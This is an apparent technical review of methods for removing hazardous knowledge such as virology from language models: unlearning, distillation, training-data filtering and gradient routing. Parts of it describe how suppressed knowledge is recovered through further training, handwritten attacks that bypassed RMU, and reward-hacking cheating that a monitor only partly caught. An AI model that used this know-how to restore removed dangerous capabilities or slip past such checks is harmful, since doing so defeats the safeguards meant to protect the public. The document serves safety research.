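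A short calculation shows what determines the damage from gradient ascent. One small step changes the loss on some other text q by about

η ∇L_F · ∇L_q.

If the forget set and q depended on separate parameters, this product would be zero, and unlearning would not harm performance on q. If every text used the same parameters in the same way, the product would be equally large for all of them.

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured the damage at different distances from the target. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject clusters and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. For each of the 100 sets, they trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to forget it. The table shows the average results of gradient ascent on Llama, including accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages.

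| Text tested | Perplexity multiplied by | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 5.20 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Other passages in the same domain | 3.80 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Passages in other domains | 2.42 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rose by about 1.65 on the text the model was supposed to forget, 1.34 on neighboring subjects and 0.88 on distant text. The increase on distant text was more than half that on the target text. These results fit neither sealed modules, which would have kept the damage inside one domain, nor uniform entanglement, which would have spread it evenly. The simplest explanation is that the model's computations for different texts overlap to different degrees. All the texts require English grammar, neighboring subjects also share vocabulary and background knowledge, and some of what the model learned about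 a passage is useful for little else.

Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 in the same domain and 2.9 elsewhere. The last two figures are close, so the evidence that damage declines gradually with distance from the forget set comes mostly from perplexity. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every word in a passage, including "the" and "of", so much of the distant damage may be to the model's English rather than its knowledge. Even on the forget set, where perplexity rose fivefold, the model could still answer most of the questions it had answered correctly before unlearning.

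Part of the damage also comes from the method. Su and colleagues used gradient ascent without a retention term, which multiplied Qwen's perplexity on the forget set by 12.85. NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model to match an adjusted version of its own predictions, multiplied it by only 1.05 to 1.65. These methods did much less damage, which still faded with distance, but they also caused far less forgetting. A fair comparison would measure the damage at equal amounts of forgetting.

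Some forget sets did broader damage than others, and some domains were more vulnerable. Su and colleagues tried to predict the damage before any unlearning, and the best single predictor was the distance between the forget set and the tested text, measured by a separate text-embedding model. For Llama, predictions from this kind of distance alone had rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.60 with the actual damage, depending on the method. Baser and colleagues found something similar for edits to single facts. Medicine is close to virology, so a developer should expect it to be among the subjects damaged most when a model unlearns virology.

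### Whether the knowledge is still there

If a model regains knowledge of a subject after a little further training, unlearning may never have removed that knowledge, or the model may have quickly relearned it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They use a strict definition of removal, under which a fact that nobody could infer from general knowledge is removed only if the mutual information between the final weights and that fact is zero. For example, if unlearning has removed whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, the weights should be the same as if the other year had been correct.

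To estimate this, they made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of different events, then retaught it some of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help a model guess the year of another, so any improvement on the facts it wasn't retaught must come from information that was still in the weights. As a check, they used the same training to teach some invented birthdays to a model that had never seen any of them. Its accuracy on the other birthdays was at most 31.2%.

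For knowledge from the model's original training, accuracy on the untaught facts returned to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy. This held for gradient ascent with a retention term, RMU and training on wrong answers. The figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model can guess some answers correctly. If the original model scored 65% on four-choice questions, 88% of that would be about 57%, which keeps roughly 80% of the original's margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

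For facts that the model had learned in a brief extra round of training, however, two of the three methods left accuracy below 35% of the original, close to what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that such late additions are superficial and easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks like TOFU, which train a model on invented facts and then remove them, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for virology.

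Later studies have mostly agreed that knowledge survives unlearning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on Yi-6B, whose accuracy on the forget set was 78.9% before unlearning. All six lowered it, but further training often restored it to nearly the original level, including to about 77% after two of the methods. The model's internal representations had hardly changed. When the researchers made a model unlearn one set after another, its performance sometimes collapsed on everything. Even then, further training could restore it fully, so a very low score is poor evidence that anything has been erased. In other cases the collapse was permanent, but the model lost its general abilities too. The researchers found only one case that seemed to be permanent forgetting of the target alone.

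Xu and colleagues used the forgotten material in some of their recovery tests, so the models could have relearned part of it. But the models also recovered, though more slowly, after training on unrelated text, which could not have taught the missing content. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports results on the TOFU benchmark for the comparison Yoon and colleagues recommend, with a model that never had the knowledge. Models treated with gradient ascent or NPO regained the forgotten facts rapidly, while a model retrained without those facts learned them most slowly.

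For a broad capability, this comparison may be the only option. Deeb and Roger point out that the ability to write code is hard to divide into independent pieces. But the comparison model needs to be as capable as the other model in everything else. A model that knows medicine well will probably learn virology quickly even if it has never encountered the subject, because much of virology follows from what it already knows.

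*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, for five methods including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, forgotten knowledge was often easier to recover through questions that required several steps of reasoning than through direct questions. Derivability may also explain this result, since the models could have worked out the forgotten facts from others they retained. Alternatively, the unlearning may have blocked only direct recall.

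Researchers would like a way to detect surviving knowledge that doesn't require restoring it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes a measure of how accessible a model's forgotten facts are. Models with higher scores tended to recover more forgotten knowledge, with a correlation of 0.33 after adjusting for how well they had seemed to forget and how capable they remained. But the measure could not predict which facts would return, so it cannot confirm that any particular fact is gone.

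### Training a fresh network on the outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* whether unlearning would last if it changed a model's behavior perfectly. They trained one network with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second on the English alone. Then they trained the first to imitate the second until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. When they later trained both on Korean, the first learned it much faster.

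The two networks behaved alike, so the difference must have come from something left in the weights. Like the two skull networks of Kumar and colleagues, they had matching outputs but differed internally. Every method that works only on outputs has this problem, even if it produces exactly the intended outputs.

Lee and colleagues then trained a third network, with random starting weights, to imitate the outputs of the English-only network, a method called distillation. The third network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only network did, so distillation had passed on the behavior without the hidden knowledge.

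In practice, a developer has no model that completely lacks the unwanted ability to copy from, so the researchers applied ordinary unlearning to a model and distilled the result into a fresh network. The fresh network regained the forgotten ability much more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a network trained on filtered data. This worked for removing Korean, and for removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. It worked less well when the initial unlearning had gone badly. In the arithmetic test, the unlearning method RMU left the model with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for the best method, and the distilled network was less resistant to relearning the removed skills.

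Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before the distillation. They set its weights to

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β scales the noise and α ranges from 0 to 1. Raising α made the removal more durable and the repair more costly. At the strongest setting, the network resisted recovery as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It needed 60 to 80% of the computing power, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

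Sixty percent of the cost of training a large model is still enormous. But developers often distill large models into smaller ones anyway, and unlearning before they do would add little cost.

The method has so far done less well on a realistic target. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B and tested the model on WMDP's biology and computer security questions. The removal became more durable, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

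Distilling an unlearned model into a new network does not require anyone to locate the unwanted knowledge, and that knowledge need not be confined to a module. But distillation does not make entangled subjects easier to separate. The new network can learn only the medical knowledge that still appears in the unlearned model's outputs, so it will also lack any that unlearning suppressed by accident.

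### Whether to call it unlearning

Under the strict definition, unlearning should produce a model that matches one retrained without the forget set. Few of these methods are designed to do that, and Yoon and colleagues argue that most of them need other names. They would describe gradient ascent and NPO as suppressing likely outputs, and RMU as obscuring internal representations. In their view, WMDP measures how well a capability is suppressed, because it does not specify which training documents a model should forget.

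They think the shared name is harmful because researchers can promise one thing and test another. Suppose a company trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by a competitor's model, and later has to remove the influence of that training. Under the usual tests, the removal succeeds if the model fails on the original problems. But if the training also made the model better at mathematics in general, and it keeps that improvement, the influence is still there.

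Gradient ascent may be unable, even in principle, to meet the strict standard of matching a model retrained without the forgotten data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves that if two linear models learned the same data in different orders, gradient ascent makes their predictions diverge exponentially. After enough steps, at least one of them must be far from the retrained model. The proof does not cover transformers, but it shows that the right update can depend on the model's training history as well as on what it should forget.

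Others use "unlearning" more broadly, with good reason. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) observes that a request may concern a fact or capability whose training sources nobody knows. The virology request is an example. Our developer does not care which documents taught the model about viruses, and would be dissatisfied with a perfectly retrained model that could still answer dangerous questions using what it had learned elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues accept that such goals are legitimate, and would accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" if each came with its own guarantee and tests.

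Suppression may be enough for some purposes. If a company keeps its model's weights private, the main danger is that users will get the model to output the suppressed information, and it may not matter whether the weights still contain it. Li and colleagues had this situation in mind when they proposed giving the public an unlearned model and approved users, such as virology researchers, the original. Deeb and Roger also acknowledge that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach.

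It is difficult to know how hard suppressed knowledge is to recover. Li and colleagues reported that an automated attack failed to extract an answer from a model they had unlearned with RMU after 2,500 steps, although it had succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50. But they tried only one prompt for each of two subjects, and according to Deeb and Roger, people later bypassed RMU with handwritten attacks. Suppression also offers little protection once a company publishes the weights or lets customers train the model further, because the results on recovering knowledge through further training then apply directly. Removing virology from a model's weights doesn't help either if the model can look up the same material in a connected database.

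## Leaving the data out of training

If a model never trains on text about virology, it has no stored virology to separate from its knowledge of medicine, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the network is modular. Data filtering also meets the strict definition of unlearning, since the model trains only on the retain set. But someone still has to decide which text counts as virology, and the model may work out the missing knowledge from other text or get it from a user.

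### Models that never read the papers

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, the benchmark on which RMU had looked successful. Many of these questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, and for 32% of them, three other language models all picked the right answer without being shown the question. The researchers dropped that 32%. They also ran a harder version of the test, which never shows the model the four options together and instead measures the probability it assigns to each one.

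To build the filter, they had a language model read about 15,000 research papers on the unwanted topics and list technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. The final list had 6,178 terms. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of them. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the last stage, which used 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, it used a small classifier to review the flagged documents and let some back in.

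| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on either hazardous-biology test, so filtering removed nearly all of the model's margin over guessing on the harder version, but only about half of it on multiple choice. The remaining margin on multiple choice may come from test-taking tricks that still work after the cleanup, or from general biology that helps a model rule out wrong answers. General ability hardly changed. Nearly all of the weak filter's apparent gain comes from one test of predicting a passage's last word, so it is little evidence that filtering improves a model.

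The unfiltered model had learned little of the tested material. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with far more training, scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. It is less clear how much filtering would lower the score of a model that good.

### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on unwanted text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, much as unrelated text had undone other unlearning methods, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

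Filtering's advantage over unlearning varies a lot between studies. In the Wikipedia experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a model treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology to match an unfiltered model, while models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover from document filtering as from RMU, and 13 times as many to recover from token-level filtering.

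None of these amounts would stop a determined person with some money. The longest retraining run by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two processors. They argue that good training text may be the real obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. But that depends on the subject, since the protein models relearned their missing viral families for under $80.

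### Where to draw the line

The keyword list used by O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of the documents they wanted to remove from a labelled set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were ones they wanted to remove. In the main training data, the strong filter removed 8.4% of documents, most of them probably harmless. When the researchers had the classifier review the flagged documents at an ordinary threshold, it would have removed only 0.94% of the data, or about one in nine of those flagged.

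The list included "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies". A page that explains coronavirus vaccines to patients could easily contain two such terms, and our developer wants to keep that kind of text. The study doesn't show how much of this medical knowledge the models lost. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology because these subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous topics.

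A more accurate classifier does not always remove more hazardous knowledge. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Anthropic on removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chosen filter lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed about a third of the model's margin over guessing, with no significant loss on harmless tests. When the researchers filtered more aggressively, performance on ordinary chemistry and biology fell most. The classifier that scored best on artificial test documents was a large model given written instructions. But when they used it to double-check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, hazardous knowledge rose slightly compared with no filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much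 from the artificial ones, and that harm is hard to define in instructions.

Filtering is difficult partly because a single document can mix content to remove with content to keep. Rathi and Radford give the example of an article about a hydroponic farm in which one sentence mentions *E. coli* and salmonella. A document filter must keep or drop the whole article. Models can learn from many short passages like this. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

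Rathi and Radford therefore filtered single tokens. A classifier marked the medical ones, and the researchers either hid them from the model or left them visible without training the model to predict them. They wanted to remove medicine and keep biology, which is close to our developer's problem but with a different pair of related subjects. With document filtering, their largest models took about 30 times as much computing power to train as an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. With hidden tokens, the ratio was more than 7,000. The larger figure is presumably an extrapolation, since training their largest model should take only about 900 times as much computing power as training their smallest.

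The largest model with hidden tokens scored close to chance on two medical exams. One of the filtered models generated an answer that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The model's biology score fell only slightly, and its scores in other subjects didn't fall.

Filtering tokens still requires good labels. Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when the researchers added a few more errors, the filter became much less effective. A lower threshold for removal makes up for a poor classifier, but it also removes more harmless text. The classifier also detects text about medicine, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some influential passages may contain no medical knowledge.

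### What filtering suits, and what developers report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as being insulting requires no special information. They tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another group had trained without toxic and harmful text. Compared with an unfiltered model, it was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and it was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. Filtering is therefore better suited to the virology request than to the kind of disposition involved in emergent misalignment.

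Several large developers say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and lists filters designed for individual harms as future work.

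### Working out what was left out

A model can learn facts that none of its training documents state, so even a perfect filter for documents that state a fact may not keep the model from learning it. *Connecting the Dots* tested this with the unnamed city mentioned earlier. The researchers gave five large cities labels such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction from one of them to a known city. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the statements identified it. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. A single distance places the unknown city on a circle around the known one, and several circles narrow down its location.

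GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time when asked which city a label stood for. It could also answer questions about the city's country and typical food. GPT-4 did better. The models seem to have identified the city during training, because GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt and didn't let it reason in writing.

A filter that checks one document at a time would not flag any of these statements. It would also miss the training data behind a result by Betley and others, reported in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026). They trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it began to act as if it came from the 19th century in other ways too.

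But the city experiment made inference fairly easy. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, so it only had to attach a new label to its existing concept of the city. A model trained without virology data might have no such concept to connect the hints to. The training data also consisted of thousands of statements about a few cities, while hints in ordinary text are scattered among irrelevant material. The researchers thought that models of the time were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that matter for safety.

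Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives a simpler example, in which a model names the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, without writing out any steps. The model has to recall 1989 and then use it to find Camilo José Cela. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o failed to combine two newly taught facts without writing out steps, though they could combine a new fact with one learned in their original training.

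Newer models are better at such questions. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without writing out its reasoning. These questions combine facts the model already knows, so they don't test whether it could infer facts that had been filtered out of its training data. But the results suggest that older models' failures are a poor guide to what newer models can infer. Most current models also write out their reasoning, which makes combining facts easier.

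### Handing the model the missing text

A user can also supply the information a model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Shumailov and others, note that a model doesn't need to have learned harmful information in training to provide it. People use language models partly because the models can apply material that wasn't in their training data, such as the rules of a new board game pasted into the prompt. Leaving one subject out of training doesn't remove this skill, because the skill isn't specific to any subject.

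To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on the filtered topics. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts the processing of such text wherever it comes from. But none of the defenses they tried, including filtering and circuit breaking together, withstood further training when the prompt also included the abstract.

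The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the result mostly shows that the filtered models could still understand a text they were given. A task that draws on a whole field's background knowledge would need far more than an abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find the material with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model. The model might still save that person a lot of time by explaining what it found. A company that keeps its model's weights private could use this reading ability by giving a filtered model access to a virology database only when it is working for approved researchers.

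### Why a modular network would have the same problem

Suppose training had produced a perfectly modular network, with virology, immunology and genetics in separate modules and a reasoning system that could draw on them all. Deleting the virology module would have the same limitation as perfectly filtering virology out of the training data. Viruses have genes and infect cells, so the remaining modules would still contain evidence that the reasoning system could use to make inferences about viruses.

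This is the closest counterpart in a network to what Fodor called isotropy, where any belief may be relevant to any other. Superposition and reuse depend on how a particular network stores and processes information, and a different network might have less of either. But genetics is evidence about viruses however the network is built. The developer could block the inference by preventing the reasoning system from consulting genetics and immunology on questions about viruses, but then the model would be of little use to a doctor treating an infection.

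Removing the premises as well raises the question of where to stop. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model meant to forget that Paris is the capital of France must also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

Still, finding such connections takes skill, and some facts don't follow from anything else the model knows. A model might work out from general biology that a virus needs a host cell to reproduce, but not the result of a particular experiment, and much of virology consists of such results. Guesses are also unreliable. *Generalization or Hallucination?* argues, from experiments on five language models, that the same tendency to associate concepts produces both correct and false inferences. A user without expertise would have trouble telling them apart.

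Rathi and Radford's medical models provide some evidence that such gaps last. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters, when it should have narrowed if larger models could rebuild medicine from the biology they had kept. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages a filter misses or from a handful of examples in a prompt. Even then, they expect filtering to help, because a model that has to work out a subject in writing produces much more text for a monitoring system to check than one that recalls the answer.

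## Training a network with removable parts

Data filters miss some of the text they should catch, and a developer who uses them to make different models for doctors, virologists and the public has to train each model separately. Another approach is to train one model on all the text but control which parameters each text can change. If virology papers change only a known set of parameters, the developer can delete that set after training, or switch it on only for approved users. The developer doesn't have to search the trained network for virology knowledge, because they chose where to put it before training.

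### Controlling which parameters a text changes

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a general way to do this. Ordinary training handles each text in two passes. The forward pass computes the model's predictions, and the backward pass works back from the loss to find the gradient for every parameter. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged and blocks parts of the backward pass, depending on the text. In their code, a layer's output a becomes

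m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a),

where m is 1 for the neurons that this text may train and 0 for the others. The function stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The sum always equals a, so the predictions stay the same, but only the chosen neurons learn.

The researchers first tried the method on a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraws the pictures from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the last 16, and added a penalty that keeps the numbers small. A separate network that saw only the last 16 numbers could redraw 5 to 9, but it drew nearly the same blur for every lower digit. Ordinary training does not separate the digits like this, since even a network trained only on one group encodes the other group well enough to redraw it.

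Cloud and colleagues then tried to isolate virology in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "influenza" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so they clearly mattered for more than virology. A short round of training on web text repaired most of the general damage. After that and 20 steps of retraining on two biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before on biology, but only 0.03 higher on web text. The difference was almost as large when they ignored the 20 routed tokens, so the damage was not limited to those words.

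*Beyond Data Filtering* describes a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). SGTM divides the attention heads and MLP neurons of every layer into a small forget part and a large retain part, and treats three kinds of text differently.

| Kind of text | Parameters that make the prediction | Parameters that the text changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Forget part |
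| Confidently labelled as something else | Retain part | Retain part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the forget part to zero. The first rule keeps labelled biology, for example, out of the rest of the network. The second trains the rest of the network to work without the forget part, so deleting it later does little harm. The virology model had no such training, which may be why the deletion damaged it so badly.

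SGTM also blocks gradients at a different point, calculating every gradient normally and then discarding the ones for the retain part. The formula above instead stops the signal at a neuron's output, which changes the gradients of all the earlier layers the signal would have reached.

### Where unlabelled text goes

Most of what the model learns from unlabelled biology still ends up in the forget part, even though the third rule lets this data change every parameter. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption and suggest an explanation. Labelled biology first creates features in the forget part that are useful for biology in general. Those features are also active when the model processes unlabelled biology, so they improve its predictions there. This leaves smaller errors to correct, so training does less to build the same features in the other parameters.

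Absorption requires the forget part to be active on unlabelled text. An earlier design, DEMix, gives each domain its own expert, a separate MLP in each layer, and sends each text only through the expert for its label. Cloud and colleagues compared DEMix with gradient routing on children's stories, trying to remove the ability to write about forests and trees. When some forest stories had no label, DEMix sent them through the general expert, which learned from them, so deleting the forest expert removed none of the ability. Gradient routing still removed a good deal of it, more than filtering did with the same incomplete labels, though the model became worse at other stories.

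The SGTM researchers measured how much unlabelled data leaks into the network outside the forget part. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, leaving 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the forget part, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. This means about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked, whereas with data filtering, everything the filter misses leaks. Among models with 8 to 64 million parameters, larger ones had less leakage. English and Spanish are fairly easy to separate, though, because they share few words.

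There is less agreement about the mechanism. In the bilingual model, Spanish text produced larger gradients in the forget part than in the retain part, relative to the size of the parameters, even when nothing forced it to. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended routing to the reinforcement learning of language models and used it to remove cheating that a monitor only partly detected. They did not find a strong separation of gradients in exploratory tests, and they call their evidence for absorption weak.

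### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The Wikipedia experiment mentioned earlier also tested SGTM, alongside a weak filter that dropped biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. The model had 254 million parameters. In each layer, the forget part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. Biology made up 3.7% of the text, and 90% of the other articles were unlabelled.

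*Beyond Data Filtering* makes the losses comparable by converting each one into the computing power an ordinary model would need to reach it. On biology, the SGTM model did as well as an ordinary model trained with 99% less computing power, compared with 95 to 96% less for the filtered models. The method also weakened the model on general subjects, where it did as well as an ordinary model trained with 5 or 6% less. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, the equivalent reduction in computing power was 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one.

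The 38% matters most to our developer. The weak filter removed the same biology articles, so its 7% is roughly what neighboring subjects lose when those articles are missing. SGTM removed much more. The researchers say it learned less of the biology in neighboring articles but kept more of their other content than the strict filter did. But absorption could remove content the developer wants. An unlabelled medical article that resembles biology will partly train the forget part, and deleting that part will remove some of what the article taught, whether or not it was biology.

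The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of further training to relearn the removed biology knowledge, the same number as after strict filtering and far more than the 13 million needed after RMU. At first, though, it relearned biology faster than a weakly filtered model with equal general ability, so the removal was partly superficial.

Even before the deletion, the model had learned only as much biology as an ordinary model would with 85% less computing power, so it would have been of little use to approved biologists. In another version, the researchers gave biology 256 neurons per layer and let training on biology change the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and the matrices that write MLP outputs to the residual stream. The shortfall was then 30% before deletion and 88% after it. Because the researchers made both changes at once, it is unclear whether biology needed more neurons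 or more access to shared parameters.

### One module for each restricted subject

Roland and colleagues designed their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), to produce a full model as well as restricted ones. Each layer has a full-sized core MLP and a small extra MLP for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + … + m₄E₄(h),

where h is the input, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

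During training, a virology paper passes through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but updates the core only with some probability (0.5 in the main experiment). General text always updates the core, and with probability 0.2 it also passes through one randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with modules switched on. Since each module can be kept or removed, one training run with four modules produces 16 possible models.

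Roland and colleagues report results as compute ratios. They record how an ordinary model's loss on a subject falls during training, then find the point where that model reached the loss of the model they are testing. The ratio is

(training steps the ordinary model needed to reach that loss) / (all of its training steps).

Suppose an ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 2.00 on virology. If a restricted model has a loss of 2.10, which the ordinary model reached at step 6,000, the compute ratio is 0.6. Loss falls slowly late in training, so in this example a loss only 5% higher corresponds to 40% less training. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean the restricted model has 60% of the ordinary model's knowledge.

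They first tested GRAM on children's stories sorted into 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. They compared it with separate models trained on filtered data, an unlearning method and DEMix. They also tried low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a network's weight matrices. They trained these on each restricted topic after training the core without that topic. A good method has high scores in the first two columns and low scores in the last two.

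| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering, and retraining undid almost all of the unlearning. The filtered models still scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because most of what helps predict a story about aliens also helps predict other stories. DEMix has no shared core, so each expert had to learn basic English from its own share of the data.

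The main experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again performed about as well as five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the training compute. With the virology module on, its compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. In a sample sentence about the herpes virus, switching the module off made specialized words such as "latency" and "viral" harder to predict but had little effect on the grammar.

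This result is less informative about medicine. The general text consisted of educational web pages, code and scientific papers, and the researchers reported one average score for all of it, so a large loss in medicine could go unnoticed. The core probably also learned some virology from the web pages, so the module may have held only what research papers add.

### What separation costs

GRAM's training rules can make the separation stricter or looser. In the children's stories, when training on restricted topics never updated the core, the compute ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.88 on the topics to keep. When it always updated the core, these ratios rose to 0.97 and 1.04. But the ratio on removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89, and retraining raised it to 0.97. Sharing parameters improved the model on all topics but made the removal nearly useless. Ordinary training does nothing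 to discourage this sharing, which may be why capabilities become entangled.

Roland and colleagues found that low-rank adapters did about as well as GRAM on the four real subjects when every text had a correct label. Both methods performed similarly to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At 100 million parameters, replacing GRAM's modules with adapters made little difference when the training procedure stayed the same, so the procedure seems to matter more than the kind of removable part.

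Adapters did worse than GRAM in two other tests. Switching on several adapters at once generally harmed the model's performance, whereas GRAM's modules worked together even though the model had never been trained with all of them on. The second test used a model with 400 million parameters and left half of the training text unlabelled. With filtering and adapters, unlabelled virology had to be treated as general text, and both methods still scored 0.85 on the removed subjects. GRAM used unlabelled text to train the core and all the modules, and scored 0.60. Its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for the other two.

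Removal became more effective as the models grew, with both GRAM and filtering. The researchers suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of English, which it can get from any text, while a larger one learns more that is specific to each subject. They ran the 2- and 5-billion-parameter experiments only once each. They also changed how they combined gradients for the largest model, which they think made its score on retained virology too high.

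### Why ordinary experts do not match subjects

Many large models already contain separate parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If one expert specialized in virology, deleting it might remove that capability.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) show in *EMO* why this usually fails. They grouped tokens by the experts an ordinary model sent them to, and the groups were categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A virology paper contains all of these, so it uses experts that every other text needs too. The router chooses experts for each token separately, and training doesn't reward it for sending tokens on the same subject to the same experts. Training usually penalizes uneven use of the experts, but *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) points out that balanced use is not the same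 as specialization.

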